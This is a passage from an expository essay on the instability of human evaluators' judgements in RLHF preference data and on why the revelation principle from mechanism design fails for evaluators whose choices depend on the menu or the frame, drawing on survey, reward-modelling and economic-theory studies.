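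Survey researchers have studied unstable answers since the 1960s. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions hardly predicted their later answers to the same questions. Such answers came to be called *non-attitudes*, and people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Paul Slovic developed the idea of a *constructed preference*, which a person puts together when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They are concerned about answers that have no preference behind them, and about answers that depend on features the model shouldn't learn from, such as wording or order.

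### The same question a few days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their judgments of chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% for answers they had originally called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better".

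If people chose the answer they favoured 80% of the time, the match rate would be 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. These results are therefore compatible with real preferences and a fair amount of error, though a developer who relied on the repeated-comparison check would estimate these people's attention at only 36%. The study had ten participants, so the figures are rough, and a change to "about the same" would count as a mismatch. The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too unreliable and used only the strong ones for their reward model.

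Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some characteristics favoured one patient and some the other.

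Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model of each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed. Some people's way of deciding must have changed, because random error around a fixed preference wouldn't produce this pattern. Some came to rely on fewer characteristics, while others changed in ways that looked random. Someone who has reconsidered who should get a kidney has a new preference, and a developer who averages it with the old one for training may end up with a view the person never held.

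The study follows the design of a smaller one, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which had fewer than 50 participants. In the larger study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only about a third of them completed three sessions. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average, so the results may understate how much people's answers vary.

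### Different scores for identical outputs

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in existing datasets, including PRISM. For that dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) had people rate chatbot outputs on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", whose position gave a score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of nearly identical prompts from the same evaluator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent.

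This figure overstates the problem. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical outputs. In the others, the evaluator had scored two different answers and may have liked one better. The better evidence of instability is the 44 pairs in which the prompt, output and model were all the same. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One evaluator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

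Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including all the ones involving greetings and other pleasantries. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one evaluator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled yet.

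The 44 cases include only those where the scores differed, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among evaluators' answers generally. The classification also depends on a researcher's judgement about whether an output gives anyone a reason to like or dislike it. PRISM shows up to four outputs at once, so an evaluator might score a greeting higher when the others are worse. In later turns of a conversation, evaluators rate two outputs from the same model together, so some of the identical outputs may have appeared together.

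### Different wordings of a harmful request

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three pairs.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Evaluators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
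|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many people gave the two wordings very different ratings, but the differences went about equally in both directions, so the averages barely differ. Random error could produce the same result, and only ratings of the same wording on two occasions could rule it out. The reactor prompts are better evidence of a frame effect because their averages differ by 15 points.

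Even so, the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. In the higher-rated prompt, the user asks how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and in the other, the user asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which some people may have read as an engineering problem. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. They also surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts and found a statistically significant shift in one pair.

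### Filtering out inconsistent evaluators

Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each evaluator in PluriHarms an *inconsistency ratio*. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the evaluator's ratings within a theme) / (variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all that the evaluator rated)

A ratio near 0 means the evaluator rates everything within a theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset.

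Evaluators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than evaluators above it. If high ratios reflect unstable answers, the instability makes the average rating more permissive, even when a developer averages over many people. The developer also couldn't avoid the problem by selecting evaluators on age, education, politics or psychological traits, because these predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio.

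According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the most inconsistent evaluators changes the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The 13 points, however, are the gap between the two halves of the sample, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The classifications come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five evaluators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from the full sample, the classification changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% appears to add these two numbers.

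Changing 11% of classifications is still a lot for a dataset used to determine what a model refuses to do. But Li and colleagues chose borderline cases, aiming for 64% of the prompts to come from the middle of the scale, where a small shift can flip a majority. Filtering would probably change fewer classifications in a more ordinary set.

A deeper problem with the ratio is that it is calculated without asking anyone the same question twice. Suppose Iris rates every prompt about drugs 80 and every other prompt 20. Jonas rates a prompt 80 if it asks for instructions and 20 if it asks for information, and every theme contains equal numbers of both. Iris has a ratio of 0 and Jonas has a ratio of about 1, the same as someone who answers at random, even though Jonas may give exactly the same ratings every time.

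A developer who filtered by this ratio would exclude Jonas and lose his opinion that asking about a dangerous subject can be harmless. People who judge a prompt by its subject may consider more prompts harmful than people who judge it by what it asks for, which could also explain why low ratios go with high ratings.

Li and colleagues found evidence that some of the disagreement reflects real differences between people. Evaluators who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated evaluators gave lower ones. Such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% in combination with each other. But safety models also predicted a person's ratings better when they were adapted to that person. Adapting them would not have helped if the ratings had been pure noise, although part of the gain may come from people simply using the scale differently.

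### Evaluators who don't notice that their choice has changed

In a 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI outputs. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. For four of the 20 pairs, participants next saw the output they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to explain their choice. They pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

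The explanations suggest that some participants who didn't object to the swap did have a preference. In 34.5% of cases, participants didn't object but gave reasons that fitted the output they had originally chosen. In 21%, their reasons fitted the substituted output, and in another 35.5% their reasons were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". The page showed only one output, so participants couldn't compare it with the other. Some may have trusted the page over their memory, or just wanted to finish.

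Developers therefore can't rely on evaluators to notice mistakes in the record, and a convincing explanation of a choice doesn't prove that the evaluator made it. But the swap came after the comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would choose differently if they saw the same two outputs again. Wu leaves that test for future work.

### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

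Wu also measured the effect of wrong labels by reversing a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models on the result. The *reward margin* is the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected output on a separate set of test pairs. For a model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for one with 2 billion, it halved at 32.6%.

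The usual accuracy measure, the share of test pairs in which the preferred output scores higher, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed, by 2.5 points at 20%, and by 4.5 points at 30%.

Wrong labels shrink the gaps between scores but usually leave the better output ahead, so the reward model's accuracy looks normal. With a sixth of the labels wrong, for example, a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.40 under the Bradley-Terry formula. But the fine-tuned model learns less from the evaluators, because halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight τ.

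Unstable evaluators do less damage than these percentages suggest. Someone who clicks at random gives the wrong label only half the time, so between a third and two-thirds of all labels would have to be random to halve the margin. The share of swaps that participants missed doesn't measure how many labels are random. But random clicks may be concentrated on close comparisons, where Wu found that errors do more damage. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those of the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

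### Beliefs about what a model can do

An evaluator's answer can also change because she learns something about the system she is helping to train. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short route is better if the car drives perfectly, but the long one is better if it sometimes swerves. Two evaluators who both want the car to arrive quickly and safely may disagree about which route is better because they have different opinions of its driving.

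One experiment used videos of a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first saw the car drive well, others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. The car drove legally in both videos of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Leaving aside ties, a random participant from the crash group would show a stronger preference for cautious driving than a random participant from the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

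Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it isn't clear which of the two videos mattered. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analysed only 138, mostly because of failed attention checks, and used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. They didn't test language models, but something similar could easily happen when people evaluate them. If Nadia thinks a chatbot often gets doses wrong, she may prefer an output that refers people to a pharmacist, even when the other output gives the correct dose.

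The crash video gives the evaluator information about the car, so its effect differs from a frame effect. It changes the information component of her type, s, but not her tastes. Changing her answer may be reasonable, but the developer needs to know what she believed when she gave it. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that training usually worked best when evaluators had nearly accurate beliefs about how reliably the system would act.

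### Which judgements are stable

Disagreement between evaluators is not in itself a sign that each person's answers are unstable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two outputs were, then rated some of the same pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. The researchers report that individuals' ratings were highly stable, but agreement between people on whether two outputs had similar meanings was only 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evaluators seem to have had settled standards that differed from person to person, although they were judging similarity, which isn't the same as having a preference.

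Averages can be stable even if individuals' answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and found almost the same overall results in each, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. This suggests that random error had little effect on the overall results, since it largely cancels out in a big sample. But the test can't detect frame effects, because both halves used the same question and interface, so any effect of the wording would be present in both.

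It is therefore reasonable to assume that evaluators have a stable type when one option is clearly better. In the kidney study, people changed only about 6% of their answers on the easiest comparisons, and nearly 90% of evaluators gave similar ratings to the two harmless prompts about Goldman Sachs. For close comparisons between chatbot answers, evaluators seem to have a weak preference, which a developer can estimate from repeated answers but not from one label. For difficult moral trade-offs, the preference itself may change within two weeks. Evaluators may have no preference at all when an output, such as a greeting, gives them nothing to judge.

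The evidence for framing effects in preference data comes mainly from a few reworded prompts about harm, so it is weaker than the evidence for plain inconsistency. It is also hard to tell how many judgements in a typical dataset are stable, because evaluators for the most widely used datasets rarely judge the same output twice.

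## Why the revelation principle fails for evaluators whose choices depend on the menu or the frame

In the proof of the revelation principle, participants report their types and the designer plays the original game for them, which removes every message that no type would have sent. This shrinks each participant's menu of possible outcomes. The change is harmless if participants have a fixed ranking of the outcomes, because they would have turned down the missing ones anyway, but some people choose differently from a smaller menu.

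### A button that nobody presses

Suppose a developer lets each user choose how a chatbot will answer them. Style x is a long answer with headings, y is a short answer, and z is the long answer in one block of text. There are two types of user.

| | Choice from x, y and z | Choice from x and y |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | x | y |
| Type B | y | y |

Type A users like the headings when they can compare them with the unbroken block, but otherwise they prefer the short answer. Neither type picks z. The developer has found that type A users learn more from long answers, so it wants to give x to type A and y to type B.

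Three buttons, one for each style, achieve this. In the direct mechanism, the developer asks users whether they are type A or type B, and gives x to those who answer A and y to those who answer B. The menu is now just x and y. Type A users prefer y on this menu, so they claim to be type B. The developer can't fix this with a different direct mechanism, because users can report only two types, and honest reports of A and B have to lead to x and y.

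According to the standard proof, a participant who could have imitated another type in the old game, and chose not to, has no reason to do so in the new one. A type A user could have pressed y and chose x instead, but z was also on the screen and made x look better.

The order of the questions matters for the same reason. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, consider someone with type A's pattern of choices who first decides whether to take z and, after declining it, chooses between x and y. This person ends up with y, but would have picked x if asked about all three at once.

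### Contraction consistency and the format of the data

Type A violates *contraction consistency*, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires someone who picks an option from a large set to pick it again from any smaller set that contains it. When a person picks exactly one option from every possible set, the condition holds if and only if all their choices follow a single ranking. Assuming this condition also repairs the proof, because type A users would then pick x from the smaller menu too and therefore answer honestly.

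The Bradley-Terry formula has a similar assumption built in. Its usual extension to several outputs makes each output's share of the choices proportional to exp(score), so the ratio of x's share to y's is the same whether or not z is on the screen. If evaluators behave like type A, the reward model will depend on how many outputs the developer shows at once.

Suppose 70 of 100 evaluators are type A and 30 are type B, and each mistakenly swaps x and y 10% of the time. When evaluators see all three outputs, 66% choose x and 34% choose y, so training gives x a score 0.66 higher than y's. When they see only x and y, 90% choose y, so training gives y a score 2.20 higher than x's. If x and y start out equally likely and the penalty is light (τ = 0.1), a model trained on the three-way choices produces x more than 700 times as often as y, while a model trained on the pairwise choices almost never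 produces x.

Asking for complete rankings leads to the same conflict. A type A evaluator who ranks x first out of three gives the label "x is better than y", but would give the opposite label if shown that pair alone. Nobody has lied in either case, and collecting more labels would only strengthen the evidence for the two reward models' opposite conclusions.

Type A shows the *attraction effect*, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Researchers first identified it in 1982 and have since found it in various settings (de Clippel, 2012, *Behavioral Implementation*). Studies of people who judge AI outputs have mostly repeated or reworded questions instead of adding a third output, so there is little evidence on how common the effect is among evaluators.

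### Minimising regret

A person can violate contraction consistency without being confused or careless. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage described *minimax regret*, a rule for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. Regret is how much better the best available option would have turned out than the one chosen. Someone who follows the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

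Suppose Nadia has to choose a bonus plan before she knows whether the next batch of comparisons will be easy or hard.

| Plan | Bonus for an easy batch | Bonus for a hard batch | Largest regret if only F and G are offered | Largest regret if all three are offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | $6 | $2 | $5 | $5 |
| G | $2 | $7 | $4 | $8 |
| H | $10 | $0 | not offered | $7 |

If the developer offers only F and G, Nadia picks G because her maximum regret would be $4, the amount she would miss if the batch were easy. If the developer adds H, which pays $10 for an easy batch, her maximum regret from choosing G rises to $8, so she picks F. Removing H therefore changes her choice, even though evaluators like her never choose H.

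The revelation principle can therefore fail for people who follow a precise rule. *Menu-dependent preferences and revelation principle* (Saran, 2011) identifies the menu-dependent preferences for which the principle holds. A weaker form of contraction consistency is enough, but the principle can fail for minimax-regret preferences.

Barlo and Dalkıran (2022), in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, credit Saran with first showing that the revelation principle fails for people whose choices depend on the menu or the frame. They adapt one of his examples, in which two participants minimise regret and neither knows the other's type. The direct mechanism cannot achieve one of the designer's goals because honest reporting is not an equilibrium, but a mechanism with additional messages can.

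### Decoy messages

The usual definitions of equilibrium and strategyproofness compare utilities, which type A doesn't have. De Clippel replaces them with definitions based on choices. A message is dominant for a participant if, whatever the others do, it leads to the outcome the participant would pick from the menu their actions leave available. For someone with a single ranking, this matches the usual definition.

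With this definition, de Clippel proves a *weak revelation principle* for dominant strategies. The designer can still ask for types and base the outcome on the honest answers alone, but may have to add messages that nobody is expected to send, which de Clippel calls decoy messages. The proof relabels each message that some type sends in the original mechanism with the name of that type, and leaves all the other messages in place. Because every menu stays the same, each type makes the same choice as before. In the chatbot example, the developer would ask "Are you type A or type B?" and add a third answer that leads to z.

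This version is less useful to a designer looking for a good mechanism. Under the original principle, the designer has to check only one menu for each participant, the one made up of the outcomes intended for that participant's possible types. When participants don't know each other's types, Barlo and Dalkıran show that this test is replaced by a condition they call *quasi incentive compatibility*. Some menu must contain all the intended outcomes, and each type must pick its own intended outcome from that menu. A mechanism that achieves the goal in equilibrium exists if, and only if, this is true for every participant. With two intended outcomes and ten other outputs that could serve as decoys, a developer might have to check 1,024 menus instead of one.

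Decoys can also achieve things that the classical theorems rule out. In another of de Clippel's examples, a committee has to hire one of three good candidates, a, b and c. Each resembles a weaker applicant, a′, b′ or c′. Suppose the committee is Iris and Jonas. Some types of Iris are subject to the attraction effect, so they pick b when b′ is added to a, b and c, whichever good candidate they would otherwise choose. The rule lets Iris decide unless she is subject to the effect, in which case Jonas decides.

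To carry out this rule, the designer asks Jonas for his favourite among the good candidates. Iris can name a candidate, press "Jonas's choice", or press "the weaker applicant who resembles Jonas's choice". If Jonas has named b, her menu is a, b, c and b′. If she is subject to the effect, she wants whomever Jonas named, so she presses "Jonas's choice". If she isn't, she ignores b′ and names her own favourite. Jonas has no reason to lie, because his answer either makes no difference or gets him his favourite. (If Iris pressed the last button, he would get the weaker applicant he likes best, since de Clippel assumes that people rank the weaker applicants as they rank the good ones.) A direct mechanism can't do this, because it removes the weaker applicants, and Iris would then always get her own favourite from a, b and c.

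Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof choice among three candidates must always follow one fixed person's wishes, but here Jonas has some influence too. De Clippel also proves a limit on such gains. Suppose the participants might have any preferences over the possible outcomes, and the rule never picks an outcome when everyone would clearly be better off with another. Then one person still gets any option that they would pick from every set containing it. In the hiring example this person is Iris, and Jonas matters only when her choice depends on the menu.

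Decoys don't always help. De Clippel considers people who overlook some options, where what they overlook depends on the menu but not on their type. Such people can violate contraction consistency, but if at least three outcomes are possible, a mechanism can still implement only rules that follow one fixed person's choice from one fixed set.

### Inconsistent choices that do no harm

Violating contraction consistency matters only if the mechanism produces menus on which an evaluator's choices change. De Clippel gives an example in which people read a list from the top and stop as soon as an option looks worse than the one before. Suppose Iris reads a list of four caution settings, which are worth 3, 5, 2 and 9 to her. She stops at the third and picks the second. If the developer removed the third setting, she would read on and pick the fourth, so she violates contraction consistency.

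Suppose the developer asks each evaluator which setting they would pick from the whole list, and uses the earliest setting that anyone names. If the earliest setting the others name is the third, Iris's menu is the first three settings, and she picks the second. If someone else names the first, that is the only setting on her menu. Reporting the second setting gets her the outcome she would choose in both cases, so honesty is dominant. Removing an option from the middle of the list would change her choice, but this mechanism only removes options from the end.

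A developer therefore needs to know only which menus its mechanism creates and whether evaluators choose consistently across them. A menu can affect an evaluator only if she is aware of it. The chatbot user sees the whole menu as buttons. A contractor's menu, in the formal sense, is a set of possible finished models that she never sees, and her choice is affected instead by the two or three outputs on the screen. For contractors, the main danger is that the training data will depend on how many outputs the developer displays.

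### A coin toss that the designer cannot take over

For people who distort probabilities, the proof fails at a different step. Phade and Anantharam study participants who follow *cumulative prospect theory*, a model of choice under risk that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. Such people may, for example, overweight a 1% chance. They still have a stable ranking of gambles, so they don't violate contraction consistency.

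Sometimes a participant's best plan in the original game is to choose between two messages by tossing a coin. In the standard proof, the designer tosses the coin for them. This makes no difference to people who maximise expected utility, because a mixture of two equally good gambles is just as good as either. But for someone who distorts probabilities, the mixture can be worse than both.

In Phade and Anantharam's counterexample, two participants are each mildly keen with probability 1/2, reluctant with probability 3/8, or very keen with probability 1/8. The designer can choose gamble a, gamble b, or a sure outcome, c. The designer wants to choose c if either participant is very keen and otherwise to toss a fair coin between a and b. The table shows what each report is worth to a mildly keen participant if the other participant behaves as intended.

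| What the mildly keen participant does | Value to the participant |
|---|---|
| Reports honestly in the direct mechanism | 5.699 |
| Claims to be very keen and gets c for certain | 5.816 |
| Tosses a coin and sends one of two "mildly keen" messages | 5.824 |

In the direct mechanism, the participant lies. Even if the designer changed what happens when both are mildly keen, honesty would be worth at most 5.799, still less than the 5.816 from lying. The mechanism that works gives mildly keen participants two messages, one that tilts the result towards a and one that tilts it towards b. They toss their own coin to choose between the messages. Each message leaves them with a gamble worth 5.824 to them, so they no longer want to lie. The designer still gets the intended mixture of outcomes.

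So the participants are willing to reveal their type, but they want to know the result of the coin toss before they evaluate what they face. *Mediated mechanisms*, Phade and Anantharam's version with private messages, can therefore restore the principle. The designer tosses the coins, tells each participant only their own result, and then asks for their type. Honest reporting is an equilibrium whatever the message. The counterexample uses specially constructed preferences and tiny margins, so it proves that the principle can fail but doesn't show how often it would.

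Distorted probabilities also weaken strategyproofness. In another of their examples, an honest report leads to one of two gambles, depending on what the other participant reports. Each gamble is worth 2, while a lie is worth 1.99 for certain, so honesty is better whatever the other participant reports. But if the participant thinks the two reports are equally likely, the mixture of the gambles is worth only 1.985, and the participant lies. Phade and Anantharam therefore define a stricter standard, under which honesty must be best whatever the others report and whatever the participant believes about them.

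Barlo and Dalkıran (2026), in *Ex-post Behavioral Implementation*, face a similar difference between what people would choose if they knew everyone's type and what they choose before they know. They add an assumption to connect the two, and find that the revelation principle fails here too. They also repeat de Clippel's warning that such an assumption can lead to contradictions when people's choices are inconsistent.

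### The question as a frame

A menu effect occurs when adding or removing options changes an evaluator's choice. A frame effect occurs when the choice changes because the question is asked differently, even though the options stay the same. Frame effects are also a problem for the revelation principle, and another condition, which Rubbini identifies in studying people with wrong expectations, helps to explain why.

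Rubbini keeps ordinary preferences and drops the assumption that people correctly predict each other's behaviour. He proves that the principle still holds if a theory of how people play satisfies three conditions:

- *Independence of irrelevant actions.* Removing messages that nobody sends doesn't change how people play. This resembles contraction consistency, and Rubbini notes the similarity to Saran's result.
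- *Separation invariance.* Giving a message a duplicate, so that two types who sent the same message can send different ones, doesn't disturb the outcome.
- *Outcome consequentialism.* Renaming the messages makes no difference.

Rubbini considers the renaming condition mild and expects most theories of play to satisfy it, but real people may not. If more evaluators press a button labelled "Protect the user" than a button with the same effect labelled "Refuse the request", renaming has changed the result. A direct mechanism renames everything, because it asks participants to report their type instead of giving them buttons for outcomes.

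Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model people whose choices depend on the frame. In ordinary choice theory, a person picks an option from a set A. In their model, the choice also depends on a frame f, such as the order of a list, the default option, or how many options the person has time to consider. They count something as a frame only if it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options.

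Suppose Omar is choosing between direct and cautious answers on a settings page. Direct answers are worth 5 to him and cautious ones 4, but he adds 2 to whichever option is already ticked. If cautious answers are ticked, he keeps them, because 4 + 2 is more than 5. He also keeps direct answers if those are ticked. The developer can therefore learn from his choice only which box was ticked. Omar still has a preference in this case, and the developer could discover it by leaving both boxes unticked.

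Sometimes no single preference ranking explains an evaluator's choices. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person picks the highest option in some fixed order when in a good mood and the lowest when in a bad mood. Suppose an evaluator does this with answers ordered by length, and each mood is equally likely. When she sees a short, a medium and a long answer, she picks the short or the long one but never the medium one. A ranking that explained this would have to put the short or the long answer above the medium one. But when she sees only the medium answer and either of the others, she sometimes picks the medium one.

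Pairwise comparisons would hide this pattern. Her choices within each pair would split 50:50, so the reward model would give all three answers the same score, and the developer would conclude that she was indifferent. If the developer asked for her ranking directly, she could give an honest answer that was accurate only for her mood at the time.

De Clippel points out that a designer can fix the frame and then apply the theory within it. The revelation principle holds in that frame if evaluators satisfy contraction consistency there and the designer also asks for their types in that frame. The second condition is hard to meet because an evaluator who compares two answers reads their text, whereas a question about her ranking of styles can only describe the styles. Her report may accurately reflect what she would choose from the descriptions but poorly predict what she would choose after reading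 the answers.

### What fails and what still holds

When people's choices depend on the menu, a developer can't rule out every interface just because every honest direct mechanism fails. In the chatbot example, three buttons succeed even though the direct mechanism can't. Results such as Gibbard-Satterthwaite need new proofs before they apply to such people, and de Clippel's new version has a slightly weaker conclusion.

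The old theorems still apply to people with stable rankings, whatever interface the developer uses. If a developer's evaluators might all have stable rankings, its method has to work for that case too. The evaluators in Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case have stable rankings, so their limit on the welfare that a strategyproof method can guarantee still holds.

Even when rankings are stable, Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that participants will always play the designer's favourite equilibrium.

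Strategyproofness proofs assume that each person has one fixed utility function, so they don't cover people without a stable ranking. Suppose three evaluators each enter a setting and the developer uses the median. One of them, Iris, always wants the middle of whatever range is available. If Karim enters 4 and Jonas enters 7, she can get any setting from 4 to 7 and wants 5.5. If they enter 1 and 3, she wants 2. No single entry gets her what she wants in both cases, and it isn't clear which number would be an honest report of her ideal. The proof that the median rule is strategyproof is still correct, but it can't be used to predict what she will enter.

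Guarantees that allow for a small error are more robust. Sun and colleagues' bound on what a group can gain by lying when rewards are noisy also applies if a change of wording shifts the reported rewards slightly around a stable preference. But if new wording turned Northside's rewards from 1 and 0.5 into 0.5 and 1, the error would be 0.5 and the bound, which is twice the error, would be 1. Northside's best possible model is worth only 0.5 more to it than its worst, so a bound of 1 would guarantee nothing.

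### Describing people by everything they would choose

One reply is that these failures come from describing types too narrowly. A type that includes everything relevant a participant knows could include their whole *choice function*, a list of what they would pick from every menu in every frame. Type A would then be a definite type, "x from all three, y from x and y". De Clippel models people this way.

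This restores a clear meaning for "type", but it doesn't make people report their types honestly. The chatbot example already described type A by what it picks from each menu, and the direct mechanism still failed. Answering the question is itself a choice from a menu, and type A picks y from that menu, so the developer would still need the decoy.

A choice function is also far harder to report than a ranking. Three outputs can be ranked in six ways, but there are 24 possible choice functions, because an evaluator picks one of two outputs from each of the three pairs and one of three from the full set. With four outputs, there are 24 rankings and 20,736 choice functions. With ten outputs, an evaluator would have to say what she would pick from each of 1,013 menus, and repeat this for every frame. She would also have to predict her choices in frames other than the one she is answering in,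 and people who don't notice frame effects would find this difficult.

Even if an evaluator reported their choices completely and honestly, the developer would still have to decide which ones to respect. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious criterion. One option is *unambiguously* better than another for a person if the person never picks the other when the first is available. Type A picks x over y on one menu and y over x on the other, so neither is unambiguously better. If type A never picks z when x or y is available, then under this criterion the developer should avoid z but has no basis for choosing between x and y.

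The criterion can also classify very poor outcomes as efficient. In an example from de Clippel, the options are labelled a to z. Everyone prefers earlier letters, except that one person picks z when choosing between it and any one other option. For this person, no option is unambiguously better than z, so z counts as efficient even though everyone else considers it the worst option.

De Clippel suggests a stricter test, under which an outcome is efficient if the designer can assign each person a set of options from which that person would pick the outcome, and if these sets together include every option. The option z fails this test. The others would pick z only from a set that contains nothing else, and the unusual person would pick it only from a pair, so the sets leave out most of the alphabet. When everyone has a single ranking, both tests match the ordinary definition of efficiency.

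Both tests use only choices, and choices may reflect how people search as well as what they want. Suppose an evaluator reads only the first few outputs on a page, with the number varying, and picks the best of those. Salant and Rubinstein show that a relation based on her choices across all these cases ranks one output above another only if she both prefers it and reaches it earlier. The relation gives her preferences and her reading order equal weight. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, by contrast, argues that frames matter for welfare, even though the person choosing has no control over them.

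Consistent choices can also mislead. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who receives candidates' files in alphabetical order and always takes the top one without reading it. An evaluator who did this with outputs listed alphabetically by model name would satisfy contraction consistency and give the same answer every time. The developer could fit a single ranking to her choices, but it would only reflect the alphabetical order of the models' names.

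## Designing the question as part of the mechanism

If wording or the number of outputs on a screen changes people's answers, the interface is as much a part of the mechanism as the payments and the training formula, so a developer can design it too. The developer can add answers they expect nobody to choose, make the best answer easier to recognise, teach evaluators how to judge, or correct for unreliable answers afterwards.

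### Adding answers that nobody will choose

The direct mechanism for Iris and Jonas entered 1 for an answer of 3 and 9 for an answer of 7, then took the mean. It also had a bad equilibrium in which Iris always answered 3 and Jonas always answered 7.

Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1990), in *Implementation via Augmented Revelation Mechanisms*, remove such equilibria by adding messages to a direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose the developer gives Iris, but not Jonas, a third answer, "in between", entered as 5. If Jonas always says 7, Iris can now choose "in between" when her ideal is 7 and get 7. But then her answers depend on her ideal, so Jonas does better by being honest. Once he is honest, the third answer would raise her average loss from 4 to 8, so she has no use for it and honesty is the only equilibrium.

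Mookherjee and Reichelstein prove that this approach is general. If some mechanism leads to the desired outcome in all its Bayesian equilibria, so does an *augmented revelation mechanism*, which asks for types but also allows extra messages. Decoys, such as the chatbot button for unbroken text, are also extra messages, but de Clippel points out that they influence what people choose, while Mookherjee and Reichelstein's extra messages eliminate equilibria.

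A designer can also divide up a menu. In another of de Clippel's examples, the members of a group share a long-term goal, but each can resist only a few tempting options. Suppose two evaluators want to pick the most accurate of four outputs, but it is also the least attractive, and each evaluator can resist at most two more attractive outputs. If both choose from all four, neither will pick the accurate one, because the other three are all more attractive. The developer instead puts each evaluator in charge of two outputs. Each supports one of their own two and names a number, and the output with the higher number wins. Each evaluator can now make only three outputs win, their own two and the one their colleague supports. At most two of these are more attractive than the accurate output, so the evaluator in charge of it will support it with the higher number.

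These are theorems, and de Clippel did not test them on people. They assume that the developer knows how evaluators react to each menu. They also assume that evaluators understand what each message does, which is unlikely when the evaluators are contractors.

### Making the best answer easy to recognise

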